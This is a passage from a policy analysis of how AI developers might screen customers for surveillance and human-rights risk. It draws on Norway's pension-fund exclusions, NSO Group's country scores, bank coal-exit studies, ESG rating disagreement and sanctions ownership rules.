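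An AI developer with a percentage rule could quickly have refused any application from Cognyte, because surveillance is nearly all of Cognyte's business. The Council's questions are more useful for distinguishing between surveillance companies, such as one that supplies police forces that need a judge's warrant and one that sells to anybody. They also help when it is unclear whether a product counts as surveillance. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Hidden risk is the most expensive* (2026), a briefing for investors, warns about "spyware-adjacent" products such as digital forensics tools and equipment for inspecting internet traffic, which many ordinary companies sell. A developer could ask any such applicant when it last turned away a client, and why.

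### Two telecoms companies in Myanmar

The Japanese telecoms company KDDI and the Japanese conglomerate Sumitomo own a joint venture that helped run Myanma Posts and Telecommunications (MPT), a state phone operator in Myanmar. KDDI supplied technology and engineering, and Sumitomo advised on sales, marketing and network expansion, according to the Council on Ethics. When the armed forces seized power in February 2021, MPT came under their control. The authorities reportedly ordered the country's operators to install software that let the regime listen to calls, read messages and track phones in real time.

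The Council on Ethics' *Recommendation to exclude KDDI Corp from investment* (2023) acknowledges that nobody knew how the police and army used MPT's data, and that KDDI had no direct role in the surveillance. The Council recommended excluding both companies anyway. It presumed that KDDI knew about the monitoring. It held that companies must take more care where they know they risk contributing to extremely serious abuses, and must stop operating there if they cannot prevent them.

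KDDI replied that it had assessed the risks, tried to influence its partner, and stayed to protect its employees and keep the phones working. Keeping the phones working is a serious argument for staying, because a worse network would hurt the same civilians the Council wanted to protect. United Nations experts have called online access to information "a matter of life and death" for many people in Myanmar. The strength of the argument depends on whether MPT, one of four operators, would have failed without KDDI. The Council acknowledged the dilemma but gave more weight to the fact that KDDI's efforts had achieved little and probably would achieve little while the military ruled.

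Norges Bank was more lenient and put KDDI and Sumitomo under observation for three years in December 2023, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norges Bank places KDDI & Sumitomo under 3 year observation period* (2023). By the end of 2025 the companies had changed their agreement with the state operator, MPT, to separate their organisation and finances from MPT's, and had set up regular human rights checks. The Council took this as a sign that they were reducing the risk more systematically.

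Justice For Myanmar's *KDDI and Sumitomo must end irresponsible partnership with Myanmar junta telecom company* (2026), a statement with six other groups, names that company, MPT, among the first operators to install a new surveillance and censorship system from the Chinese company Geedge Networks. KDDI and Sumitomo answered that they had reduced their support, held no capital in MPT and were in no position to know about surveillance products there.

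The Council was judging the two companies' conduct and the campaigners were judging MPT's, so both may be right. The separation may well have reduced the companies' contribution, but it did nothing to stop the surveillance and probably left them knowing less about it. An AI developer could do the same by moving a troubling customer from a direct account to a reseller. Its revenue from the customer might fall and it would certainly know less about the customer, who would still have the model. If a company arranges not to know how its product is used, its ignorance should not count in its favor.

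### Bulldozers and the known end user

The evidence of abuse in Caterpillar's case was strong, but two steps separated the company from the army that committed it. Caterpillar builds its D9 bulldozer as a civilian machine and sells it to the US government, which transfers it to Israel through the Foreign Military Sales programme. Other firms then add armour and weapons. The company stressed that it had never sold these machines directly to the Israeli army.

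The Council on Ethics' *Recommendation to exclude Caterpillar Inc. from the Government Pension Fund Global* (2025) relies largely on a July 2024 advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court. The court found that Israel broke international law by demolishing Palestinian homes in the West Bank as punishment or for lack of building permits. The Council judged that the Israeli army had destroyed far more homes and infrastructure in Gaza than military necessity could justify. It accepted that some of the work done with Caterpillar's bulldozers might be lawful.

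The Council on Ethics had previously not recommended excluding makers of construction machinery. Its *Conflict in the West Bank and Gaza* (2025), a chapter of its report on 2024, explains that these machines are generic products that owners resell and use for many years, so it is hard to hold the maker responsible for what the end user does. In 2024 the Council assessed about 65 companies with possible links to the West Bank and recommended excluding two, both in critical infrastructure. It would recommend excluding a builder of settlements but not the producer of the building materials, and a supplier of surveillance equipment developed for Israel's separation barrier but not the maker of the police's cars or ordinary IT equipment.

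The D9 sales differed because Caterpillar knew where the machines were going. It confirmed to the Council that Israel was the only country to receive D9s through the programme, apart from perhaps a couple sent to Egypt. The US government's role as intermediary therefore did little to weaken the link. An AI developer that sells through a cloud platform also has an intermediary, but by the Council's reasoning it could not rely on that if it knew which security service was the end customer.

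When the Council asked what Caterpillar did to prevent unlawful use, the company said equipment was difficult to track after delivery and pointed to the US government's reviews. The Council found that the company had taken "no discernible steps". A developer that relies on an export licence as proof of a customer's good conduct would give much the same answer.

The Council looked at Caterpillar in 2024 but dropped the matter because the US had stopped the transfers, and exclusion is meant to deal with future risk, not to punish past conduct. In spring 2025 the new US administration let deliveries resume. Caterpillar confirmed a new order on 28 May. The Council sent the company a draft on 12 June, got no reply, and sent its recommendation to Norges Bank on 2 July. Caterpillar's own policy had not changed between the two reviews. KLP, the municipal pension company, had already excluded Caterpillar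 in June 2024.

A supplier should distinguish between a company that chooses to stop deliveries and one that somebody else has stopped, rather than looking only at whether deliveries continue. If a customer's surveillance contract lapses because a government froze the budget, the developer learns nothing from the lapse about what the customer will do when the money returns.

### Fourteen arms deliveries and no exclusions

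The separate criterion on arms sales to states at war applied only under narrow conditions:

- The company had to be selling the weapons still, or to have sold them recently.
- The company had to sell to the warring state itself, so transfers between states generally did not count.
- The weapons had to be of a kind that could expose civilians to harm, which mostly left out air defence, naval weapons, transport aircraft and various military vehicles.

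In 2024 the Council assessed 14 recent deliveries to Israel, using arms-trade data from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and other sources. The fund had already excluded the companies that sold weapons likely to affect civilians, but for other reasons. The Council contacted two more manufacturers, one German and one American, and neither had relevant deliveries under way. It looked again in 2025 and again recommended no exclusions, mainly because the remaining deliveries had ended or involved equipment that the criterion was not meant to cover.

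Before the Council asked about Gaza, other criteria, including the flat ban on makers of nuclear weapons, had already removed many large arms companies from the fund, so the lack of exclusions doesn't mean that it owned every major arms supplier to Israel. If parliament adopts the proposed exemption for nuclear-weapon makers in allied countries, some of those companies could return, and the arms-sales criterion would be among the few left to judge them by.

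The narrow conditions also explain why the Council didn't use this criterion against Caterpillar. Its bulldozers reached Israel through another government, and a bulldozer is not obviously a weapon. The Council instead used the broader criterion on serious violations of individuals' rights in war. The Council on Ethics' *Assessing the risk that companies are contributing to norm violations* (2024) describes that criterion's wording as open and says it "provides no clear guidance on how it is to be applied". Caterpillar therefore had less guidance than arms makers, who could largely tell whether the narrow criterion applied to them. But the Council needed the broader criterion to act against a company whose role the drafters had not foreseen.

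A developer drafting a weapons clause would face the same choice. It could easily define targeting software and refuse to supply it to listed states at war. It should not copy the exemption for transfers between states, because an ally can use a shared model just as well as the government that bought it.

### The tests together

The Council used no points and no weights, but it kept returning to the same questions.

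| Question | Cognyte | KDDI and Sumitomo | Caterpillar | Arms makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How serious is the abuse? | Abduction and torture in several countries | Possible war crimes and crimes against humanity | Mass unlawful destruction of homes | Serious and systematic breaches required |
| How close is the link? | Custom software, training, maintenance | Partnership with the operator that hands over data | Standard machine, known end user | Several weapon types not covered |
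| Could the company foresee it? | Yes, from public accusations | Yes, the Council presumed | Yes, it knew the destination | Not decisive |
| Is it continuing? | Yes, new evidence in December 2021 | Yes, while the partnership lasts | Halted in 2024, resumed in 2025 | Mostly not |
| Is the company reducing the risk? | Superficial answers | Some effort, little effect by 2023 | No steps | Not decisive |
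| Council's advice | Exclude | Exclude | Exclude | No action |

If the conduct had stopped, the Council closed the case, however grave the abuse. It weighed the other questions against one another, and the worse the abuse, the weaker the company's link to it could be. KDDI therefore faced exclusion even though it did not handle the surveillance software. A company's efforts to reduce the risk counted as a defence only if they worked.

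No rule set how much each answer should count, so careful people could disagree, as the Council and Norges Bank did over KDDI. A percentage rule would have avoided that disagreement, but it would almost certainly have kept KDDI, which operates in 26 countries, in the fund without anyone asking about Myanmar.

The Council was lenient towards generic products because a manufacturer loses control of a machine once it has sold it. AI developers would most like to borrow this leniency, since a general-purpose model is about as generic as a product can be. The Council's reasoning fits models whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are free to download, because those models stay in use whatever the maker later decides, as second-hand bulldozers do. It does not fit a developer that runs its model on its own servers, which supplies the model afresh with every request and can stop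 at any time.

### NSO Group's country scores

The Council's recommendations were about companies, even when it also concluded that a state had broken international law, as it did with Caterpillar. NSO Group is the Israeli maker of Pegasus, spyware that extracts data from phones. It sells only to government agencies, so it has to judge the states themselves, and it does this partly with a number.

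NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023) explains the method. Staff combine published indices of human rights, press freedom, rule of law, political stability, corruption and similar matters into a "Country Score" between 1 and 100. They also put each proposed sale in a category from A to D, with D the riskiest, according to the product, the agency buying it, the length of the licence and other factors. A grid then gives the initial risk level:

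| Country score | Category A | Category B | Category C | Category D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 60 | Low | Low | Moderate | No engagement |
| 46–60 | Low | Moderate | Elevated | No engagement |
| 26–45 | Moderate | Moderate | Elevated | No engagement |
| Below 25 | No engagement | No engagement | No engagement | No engagement |

The table has no row for a state that scores exactly 25, although NSO describes 25 as the minimum score. The risk level determines how much checking follows, from a search of news reports up to a local legal opinion and outside investigators. NSO can also attach conditions, such as training or a limit on the number of phones. Separately, it keeps a list of 58 countries it will not sell to.

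NSO Group's cut-off used to be 20. The grid in its *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021* (2021) classed states scoring between 20 and 25 as an elevated risk, and NSO could still sell to them. NSO barred "over 55" countries at the time, so raising the minimum by five points either affected very few states or had little to do with which countries were on the list.

A committee of the chief executive, the head of the sales business and the general counsel reviews every proposed sale. A five-member board committee can veto risky ones, but it includes the chief executive and the general counsel, and only one independent director. This resembles the arrangement that the theory of rules warns about, in which the people who would lose the revenue can also adjust the judgement.

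NSO reported in 2021 that it had turned down more than $300m of sales after human rights reviews. In the year to April 2021 it rejected about 15 per cent of new opportunities for Pegasus. By its 2023 figures, it had rejected about 10 per cent of new opportunities since 2021, and roughly 35 per cent by value of the deals that staff had put forward. If both shares describe the same set of deals, the rejected ones were on average nearly five times as large as the approved ones. Refusing its most lucrative clients would be to NSO's credit, but it names none of them, so outsiders can't check whether it did. The rates also exclude requests from barred countries, which never reach the committee.

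NSO's figures on existing customers are more informative because they record failures of its screening. Between 2021 and 2023 the company investigated 19 allegations of misuse and suspended or cut off six customers, losing $57m in revenue. That left 56 customers in 31 countries, so roughly one in ten had turned out to be unacceptable. Some of the six may have signed before NSO adopted its screening procedure in April 2020, but the procedure requires a fresh review every year.

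NSO has to rely mainly on its initial screening because it cannot see whom its clients target. It can inspect the log of targets only in an investigation and with the customer's permission, and it learns of most allegations from journalists and campaign groups. It can, however, shut down a customer's system. A developer that hosts its own model can also cut off customers, and it can see their requests, so it could use a looser initial test if it checked how customers used the model afterwards.

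### What the abuses suggest about the scores

Amnesty International documented the use of NSO's spyware against two Moroccan activists in 2019. Amnesty's *NSO Group's new transparency report is "another missed opportunity"* compared the company's 2021 report to a sales brochure and called on NSO to be open about its sales and contracts. In February 2025 Amnesty documented the use of Pegasus against two Serbian journalists, the third time in two years that it had found such targeting of Serbian civil society.

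NSO's latest report, published on 7 January 2026, no longer gives the number of customers the company has, has refused or has dropped over abuse, according to The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking*. John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group that tracks spyware, said NSO still had no problem selling to autocrats. Natalia Krapiva of the campaign group Access Now pointed out that Israel, which licenses the exports, had approved Pegasus sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Azerbaijan, Serbia and Rwanda. NSO did not answer The Record's requests for comment.

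Some of those sales probably predate the country scores, so they don't prove that the scores failed, but the way NSO calculates them would make failure likely. Suppose a rich, orderly dictatorship gets 10 out of 100 for political freedom, 25 for press freedom and 15 for civil society, but 65 for low corruption, 70 for stability, 75 for effective government and 65 for peacefulness. The plain average is 46, well above the cut-off, and the grid would rate a category A sale there as low risk. NSO does not publish its weights, so its own result could differ. Because effective government does not protect journalists from state spying, a seller worried about the surveillance of critics should set separate minimum scores for press and civic freedom, so that high scores elsewhere cannot offset low ones.

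### How the ratings are built

NSO uses ratings from Freedom House, an American non-profit. Freedom House has analysts score each country from 0 to 4 on 25 questions, ten on political rights and 15 on civil liberties, for a maximum of 100 points. Staff and outside advisers review the scores before publication. Freedom House also classes each country as Free, Partly Free or Not Free. It publishes no margin of error.

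V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, usually has at least five experts answer its questions about each country. A statistical model estimates how strict and how consistent each expert is, corrects for the differences, and produces a best estimate with a range around it. V-Dem combines these results into indices from 0 to 1. The range it usually reports has about a two-thirds chance of containing the true value.

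Suppose a developer refuses to serve government agencies in states that score below 0.25 on such an index. State A scores 0.28, with a range from 0.23 to 0.33, and state B scores 0.22, with a range from 0.17 to 0.27, so the developer serves A and refuses B. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 27 per cent chance that A's true score is below the threshold and the same chance that B's is above it. If the errors are also independent, there is about a one in five chance that B is freer than A.

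Scores can also be out of date after a sudden change of government. Myanmar scored 28 in the Freedom House edition of March 2021, which covered 2020, although the army had taken power a month before publication. It scored 9 in the next edition. A seller with a cut-off of 25 on that rating alone would have kept accepting Myanmar's government as a customer for the first year of military rule. Any rule based on annual ratings therefore needs a clause that suspends sales at once after a coup or the start of a war.

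Small changes in a score can also have large effects. India fell from 71 points to 67 in 2021, which moved it from Free to Partly Free. A company that served only the governments of Free countries would have had to drop every Indian ministry because of a four-point change. V-Dem also recalculates past years with each release, so a state that was below the threshold when a seller refused it may later be scored above the threshold for that same year.

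A state with a score near the cut-off can repeatedly gain and lose access. If its score runs 26, 24, 26, 24, 27 over five years, a single cut-off at 25 changes its status four times, and each change means closing or reopening accounts. With two thresholds, such as refusing below 25 and readmitting only at 30, its status changes once. The drawback is that a state at 27 may be accepted or refused depending on its history, and a refused government will call that unfair, with some reason.

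Mistakes near a threshold usually do little expected harm, as with companies close to 30 per cent, but a country cut-off applies to every public body in the state at once. That is a reason to follow the Mestad Committee and use a country's rating mainly to decide whom to question, as NSO does for every score above the minimum in its grid. AI developers that keep lists of countries they do not serve could add a middle band of countries whose ratings lead to questions instead of automatic refusal.

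The country score also applies equally to every agency in a country. Freedom House scored Serbia in the fifties in 2025, so a cut-off of 25 would have allowed sales to all its agencies, including whichever one had Pegasus. The four other states on Krapiva's list all scored below 25, so the same cut-off would have excluded their tax offices and hospitals along with their security services. A developer that sells to governments would have to ask which agency is buying and whether a court supervises it, and should not treat a passable national score as sufficient for a security service in a state like Serbia.

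## Studies and enforcement records: effects and evasion

A developer that refuses a surveillance company may reduce surveillance, or may only send the company to a rival. The closest evidence comes from banks, dozens of which have turned away coal companies since 2014, often those that earn more than a set share of their revenue from coal. These refusals are more like a developer's than the Norwegian fund's exclusions are, because a mining company that loses its bank has to find another before it can dig a new mine. When the fund sells its shares to someone else, the company keeps all its capital.

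### Banks that refuse coal companies

From 2020, the British bank Barclays would not lend to mining and power companies that earned more than 50 per cent of their revenue from thermal coal. The limit was to fall to 30 per cent in 2025 and 10 per cent in 2030. In *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, Green and Vallee (2024) collected 126 such policy statements from 82 banks and rewrote each as yes-or-no conditions to determine which loans a bank had ruled out in which year.

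Of the banks' coal policies, 42 per cent set a condition on the company's coal revenue, while 82 per cent set one on whether the money would pay for a new mine or power plant. Most banks therefore considered the loan's purpose, which is the counterpart of an AI customer's usage share. Many were also more lenient with existing clients. In 2020 half of the banks with policies refused to finance a new mine for a new client, but only 30 per cent refused to do so for an existing client.

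To compare policies, Green and Vallee listed 14 hypothetical loans and counted how many each bank would refuse. Barclays, at its strictest, would refuse 13. MUFG, a large Japanese bank that ruled out little beyond new coal power plants, would refuse two.

Green and Vallee compared what the same coal company raised from different banks in the same year, so that a fall in the company's own demand for money wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of bank policy. The 486 companies in their sample produce about three quarters of the world's coal. These companies raised less from banks with stricter policies. The effect was large for companies with a high coal share and too small to distinguish from zero for those with a low one, as expected if banks were following their own revenue conditions.

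It is harder to find out whether the companies then borrowed elsewhere. Green and Vallee measured how much each company depended on strict banks, based on its lending relationships in 2009–2013, before the banks adopted their policies. If a company got 60 per cent of its loans from a bank that later scored 0.5 for strictness, and 40 per cent from a bank with no policy, its dependence is 0.3. Companies one standard deviation more dependent issued about 20 per cent less debt a year, and Green and Vallee found no sign that they had borrowed from new banks or sold more shares instead. After 2015, a coal-fired generating unit was 41 per cent more likely to close in a given year if its owner was one standard deviation more dependent on strict banks.

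The 20 per cent estimate is not very solid. Many companies issue no debt in a given year, so Green and Vallee used the logarithm of one plus the amount issued. With many zeros, the result of that method depends on whether debt is measured in dollars or millions of dollars. The decline came mostly from companies that issued nothing. The chance of issuing any debt fell by 3.2 percentage points, or 5.6 per cent of its usual level, and the amounts issued by companies that did issue debt did not change significantly. Five banks also account for 88 per cent of the weight in the estimate.

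The estimated climate benefit has shrunk too. It was one gigaton of carbon dioxide in the 2024 version, before counting emissions from the plants that replaced the lost power, and is 0.62 gigatons in the published article, *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* (2025).

Green and Vallee measured the effect of whole policies, so their results don't show how much came from revenue thresholds alone. They do provide some evidence against the suspicion that companies choose thresholds to spare their own clients. Large banks wrote stricter policies than small ones, but the amount of coal business a bank had made little difference. However, coal was only about 6 per cent of lending at the median bank with a policy. A developer with a customer worth 12 per cent of its revenue, as two of Anthropic's were in 2025, might be more inclined to choose a threshold that spares that customer.

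### Refusals that changed little

Other studies of banks are less encouraging. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023) found that limits on lending to companies that blast the tops off mountains to reach coal led to no meaningful change in average lending or in the mining. Larger banks, banks under media pressure and banks in the affected US states were more likely to cut their loans. The economists suspect that banks announced the limits under pressure and to look environmentally responsible. Jamet and Bousquet studied 111 banks from 31 countries and found that their coal strategies were mostly partial and that lending to coal companies was still high. A bank's policy depended heavily on its home country, including how much that country relied on coal.

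Broad promises seem to have the least effect. Green and Vallee cite one study in which banks with general climate commitments divested no more than other banks, and another in which such commitments changed who got loans but did not cut emissions. They argue that a commitment must be precise and verifiable to work. This supports a numerical rule over a statement of values, though a precise ban on a named use would also qualify.

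The effect of refusal also depends on how many suppliers refuse. Green and Vallee cite a study of Operation Choke Point, a US Justice Department campaign that pressed banks to drop clients in disfavoured industries such as payday lending. The affected companies replaced all the lost credit because few banks were involved. In coal, by contrast, the banks that adopted policies had been providing 60 per cent of the industry's debt.

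A developer that refuses a customer alone is like one of the few banks in Operation Choke Point, because the customer can go elsewhere. A surveillance company can switch to a rival's model much faster than a mining company can persuade a new bank to finance a mine. Compute providers are more like the coal industry's banks, because a customer that trains large models needs a lot of equipment for months or years and can't quickly replace its supplier. A threshold shared by several large compute providers would probably change more than the same threshold at one developer. Easy switching limits what a developer can achieve by refusing, but the developer still has another reason to refuse, which is to avoid taking part in what the customer does.

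A supplier can also get round its own country's rules. Chen, Lepetit and colleagues (2026) followed 693 banks lending in 118 countries from 2010 to 2023 in *Green Transparency Policy Gaps and Hidden Regulatory Arbitrage in Global Banking*. When a bank's home country tightened its rules on disclosing climate-related business, the bank lent more to polluting companies in countries with looser rules. The parallel with AI developers is loose because disclosure rules don't require refusals, but a developer whose policy covers only contracts signed by its main company could similarly use foreign subsidiaries to supply customers it would otherwise refuse.

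One study of the Norwegian fund itself is favourable. *Are exclusions by large public investors effective*, by Chowdhury, Otchere and Uddin, examined 156 companies that the fund excluded between 2000 and 2019. After exclusion, the companies' carbon emissions fell relative to their size, their sustainability scores improved, and they spent more on equipment and research. The researchers conclude that exclusion pushed companies to behave better. That is possible, but many power companies were cutting coal in those years for other reasons, as Southern Company did while the fund still held its shares. The fund also excluded many companies for making tobacco or weapons. If the sample includes them, their carbon emissions do not show whether they stopped doing what the fund objected to.

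### Selling the dirty plant

A company over a threshold can get under it by selling the business that puts it over. In *Sustainability or Greenwashing?*, Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025) studied 888 sales of polluting industrial plants between 2000 and 2020. They compared how toxic releases at the sold plants changed from before each sale to after it with how releases changed at plants that kept their owners, and found no difference.

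The sellers might have kept the plants they could clean up and sold the ones they couldn't, or the buyers might have cut pollution at their other plants. Duchin and his colleagues therefore added up the pollution from all the buyers' and sellers' plants, and the total did not fall either.

The plants' buyers were under less pressure than the sellers. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to be privately held and 4.7 points less likely to be covered by agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues. Many already had joint ventures or supply contracts with the seller, or signed them afterwards, so the seller could keep using the plant's output. Sellers' ratings rose, and their chance of facing action from the Environmental Protection Agency dropped by about 5 points, compared with an average of 7 per cent. The size of the rise in ratings is hard to judge,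 because sellers' environmental ratings improved by an average of 160 per cent in the 2025 summary, while Duchin and colleagues put the gain at a modest 27 per cent of a standard deviation in the manuscript.

Large European companies did something similar with carbon. *Out of sight, out of mind* (Berg, Ma and Streitz, 2023) found that after the 2015 Paris Agreement, large emitters cut their emissions by 11 to 15 per cent relative to less prominent public companies, mainly by selling polluting assets and not by closing more of them. In a later version, Berg, Ma and Streitz estimate that sales moved 369 million tonnes of emissions to companies that attract less attention, largely outside Europe.

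These companies were responding to general pressure from investors and the public, and neither study tests a numerical threshold. A threshold would make the response easier to plan, because a company can calculate how much of its business it needs to sell. Suppose a company has $400m of revenue, $140m of it (35 per cent) from surveillance. To get under a 30 per cent limit, it can sell a surveillance unit with $29m of revenue, leaving $111m out of $371m, or 29.9 per cent. It could also buy a payroll business with $67m of revenue, which would bring the surveillance share to just under 30 per cent without reducing surveillance revenue.

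If the company sells the unit to a business partner, the developer may end up supplying both, because the seller passes the test and the partner may pass it too if it is large enough.

### Do companies stop just below the line?

No published study appears to have tested whether companies cluster just below a revenue threshold set by an investor or a bank. Economists have run such tests in other settings, for example on US banks that keep their assets just under the size at which stricter regulation begins.

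If each five-point band of revenue share usually contains about 40 coal companies, but a researcher finds 60 between 25 and 30 per cent and only 20 between 30 and 35, about 20 have probably moved below the 30 per cent threshold. The researcher would also have to check that this pattern did not exist before the threshold was introduced.

Some data exist to test whether companies cluster around a threshold. The campaign group Urgewald publishes a list of coal companies with their coal revenue shares, and the median share in Green and Vallee's sample was 37 per cent, so a fair number of companies should be near Norway's 30 per cent threshold. But investors and banks use thresholds from 1 to 50 per cent, which would spread any cluster over several points. Urgewald's list also leaves out most companies below 20 per cent unless they are large or expanding, and figures estimated to the nearest five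 points can hide a cluster altogether. Finding a cluster would still not show whether the companies had closed mines or rearranged their accounts.

A developer with a threshold could run the test on its own applicants. If 30 applicants in a year declared surveillance shares between 27 and 30 per cent and only four declared shares between 30 and 33, the developer should audit the first group. It should expect some gap, though, because companies that know they are over the limit may not apply.

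### Vendors who disagree

Most investors buy their figures from data vendors, and a developer with thousands of customers would probably do the same. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six vendors' ESG ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of vendors ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 means perfect agreement, and averaged 0.54, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings.

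An average correlation of 0.54 means agencies disagree a lot about which companies are worst. If two agencies' scores follow bell curves with that correlation, and each flags its lowest-scoring tenth of companies, only about a third of the companies on one list will be on the other.

To find out why the agencies disagreed, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon sorted their 709 indicators into 64 categories. Agencies could differ because they covered different topics, weighted the same topics differently, or measured the same topic differently, for example judging labour practices by staff turnover or by court cases. Measurement accounted for 56 per cent of the disagreement, coverage for 38 per cent and weights for 6 per cent. The researchers also found a halo effect, in which an agency that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in the others.

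Vendors should agree more about a company's revenue share than about its ESG rating, because a revenue share covers only one topic and has no weights. They can still measure it differently, and measurement was the largest source of disagreement over ESG ratings. The index provider MSCI says that it bases its fossil fuel figures on disclosed revenue and on estimates extrapolated from company disclosures and third parties such as campaign groups. For surveillance, one vendor might count all of a camera maker's sales to police and another only its face-matching licences, so the company could be at 45 per cent with the first and 12 per cent with the second.

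A developer could reduce the problem by writing down in advance which vendor it will use and what the vendor must count, so that a sales team can't compare figures and pick the vendor with the lower one. Using two vendors is better still, because a large gap between their figures shows which companies need human review.

### Half of a half

Ownership thresholds have a longer enforcement record than revenue thresholds because governments use them in sanctions. The US Treasury keeps a list of Specially Designated Nationals, people and organisations whose assets Americans must freeze and with whom they may not deal. Its 50 per cent rule extends these restrictions to any entity in which listed persons own a stake of 50 per cent or more, "directly or indirectly, individually or in aggregate", according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*.

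"In aggregate" means that the Treasury adds up the stakes of several listed owners, even if they have nothing to do with each other. If one owns 30 per cent of a company and another owns 25 per cent, their combined stake is 55 per cent, so the ban applies.

For indirect ownership, the Treasury doesn't multiply the shares along the chain but passes the status down. Once a company is half owned by listed persons, it counts as listed itself, and the Treasury then counts its whole stake in the next company. The two methods can give opposite answers in either direction:

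| Who owns what | Multiplying the shares | Passing the status down |
|---|---|---|
| Barred owner holds 50% of A; A holds 50% of B | 50% × 50% = 25%. B gets through | A counts as barred, so B is 50% barred-owned. B is blocked |
| Barred owner holds 49% of A; A holds 100% of B | 49%. B gets through | A doesn't count as barred, so the figure is 0%. B gets through |
| Barred owner holds 49% of A and 25% of B; A holds 60% of B | 29.4% + 25% = 54.4%. B is blocked | Only the direct 25% counts. B gets through |

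Multiplying the ownership percentages measures how much of B's profit reaches the barred owner, while passing the barred status down from owner to subsidiary comes closer to measuring who can give B orders. A developer worried about who will direct the use of its model should pass the status down. It should also set the threshold at "50 per cent or more", as the Treasury does, because a threshold of "more than 50 per cent", such as Anthropic's, lets through a joint venture in which a barred company holds exactly half.

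Some owners have reduced their stakes to below the 50 per cent threshold. In 2018 the US Treasury sanctioned the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska, along with the aluminium producer Rusal and its parent En+. In an open deal with the Treasury, he cut his stake in En+ from about 70 per cent to just under 45 per cent. The Treasury also capped his votes at 35 per cent and required a board with a majority of independent directors. It lifted the sanctions on both companies in January 2019.

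A less conspicuous way to avoid an ownership threshold is to transfer the shares to a relative. Andrey Melnichenko, who founded the fertiliser company EuroChem, was the beneficiary of the trust that owned it. The day before the European Union sanctioned him in March 2022, his wife replaced him as beneficiary. The EU sanctioned her about three months later.

The EU applies its sanctions to companies that a listed person controls as well as those the person owns. Signs of control include the power to appoint most of the board or to use the company's assets as one's own. The US Treasury's rule is based only on ownership, although the Treasury advises caution with companies that a listed person controls through a minority stake.

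The control test covers companies in which barred parties hold 49 per cent, which the ownership rule misses, but applying it takes judgement. Two banks can study the same company and disagree about who runs it, and each has to pay lawyers to assess the question. A developer could apply the ownership rule to every customer and the control test only to those in which barred parties together hold more than, say, 25 per cent.

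### The Commerce Department's affiliates rule

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters may not supply with controlled goods without a licence. For years BIS treated a listed company's subsidiaries as "legally distinct", so the restrictions generally did not apply to them. A listed company could therefore order through an unlisted subsidiary. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year* describes this as the loophole that BIS wanted to close.

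On 29 September 2025 BIS issued an affiliates rule, effective immediately, that extended its export restrictions to foreign companies owned 50 per cent or more by listed entities, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025). Like the Treasury, BIS adds together the stakes of several owners and applies the restrictions down the chain of ownership. In the notice that BIS (2025) published that November, it counts stakes held by unlisted companies that are restricted only because of who owns them.

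Under a BIS provision called Red Flag 29, an exporter that knows a customer has a listed owner but can't determine the size of the stake must get a licence before selling. Without this provision, a customer would benefit from hiding its shareholders. A developer could apply the same rule by refusing service to a customer with a known barred owner until the customer documents the size of that owner's stake.

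BIS's 50% Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks before its suspension began on 10 November 2025. The White House had announced the one-year suspension on 1 November, after trade talks with China. It was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce between the two countries. BIS has not yet considered the public's comments on the rule.

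The "legally distinct" standard applies again for now (JD Supra, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*). The data firm Kharon notes that BIS still pursues front companies and shell structures and watches unlisted affiliates.

Six weeks is too short to show whether the 50 per cent rule reduced evasion. Its suspension shows that a clear threshold offers little protection when a government has a higher priority, as Norway's coal thresholds also showed in 2025. A developer that checks customers only against the government's lists will now miss subsidiaries that were restricted in October 2025, but it can still apply the rule itself.

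### Five ways round a threshold

Customers can get around a threshold by diluting the share it measures, splitting the firm or its transactions, moving ownership, or relabelling revenue. Each method has a known but imperfect countermeasure.

| Method | Invented example | Counter | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diluting the share | A surveillance company buys a payroll business and falls from 35 to 29.9 per cent | An absolute threshold beside the percentage, as Norway added for coal in 2019 | Companies that are below both limits |
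| Splitting the firm | The company moves face tracking into a new company, and the old one applies | Judge the whole group, and go on counting a unit for some time after its sale | A sale to a stranger who later signs a supply contract |
| Moving ownership | A barred owner sells 2 of its 51 per cent to a cousin | Add up barred owners, pass the status down, test for control | Friends who hold shares under a private promise |
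| Relabelling revenue | Camera maintenance moves from "surveillance" to "facilities services" | Define the activity by what the product does, and have an outsider check the accounts | Products with both harmless and harmful uses |
| Splitting transactions | Four subsidiaries each buy $400,000 of use, under a limit of $1m | Add up all accounts under common ownership | Accounts opened through unrelated resellers |

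The plant studies support counting a unit toward its old owner after a sale, since buyers so often had business ties with sellers. A developer could treat a unit as part of the old owner for two years if the buyer is a supplier, customer or joint-venture partner of that owner. The Council on Ethics did something similar when it counted Verint's record against Cognyte. But some companies really do leave the business, and a two-year wait reduces their reward for doing so. The seller should be able to end the wait early by showing that it no longer buys from the unit or shares staff with it.

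A company can lower its surveillance share by relabelling a small part of its revenue. In the example of a company with $140m of surveillance revenue out of $400m, moving $25m of maintenance to another line in the accounts cuts the share from 35 to 28.75 per cent. The definition of surveillance revenue should therefore include installation, training, hosting and repairs sold with a surveillance product. Public tenders and product manuals help to check how a company classifies its revenue, because a company that calls its software "city analytics" in its accounts still has to tell the police what the software does.

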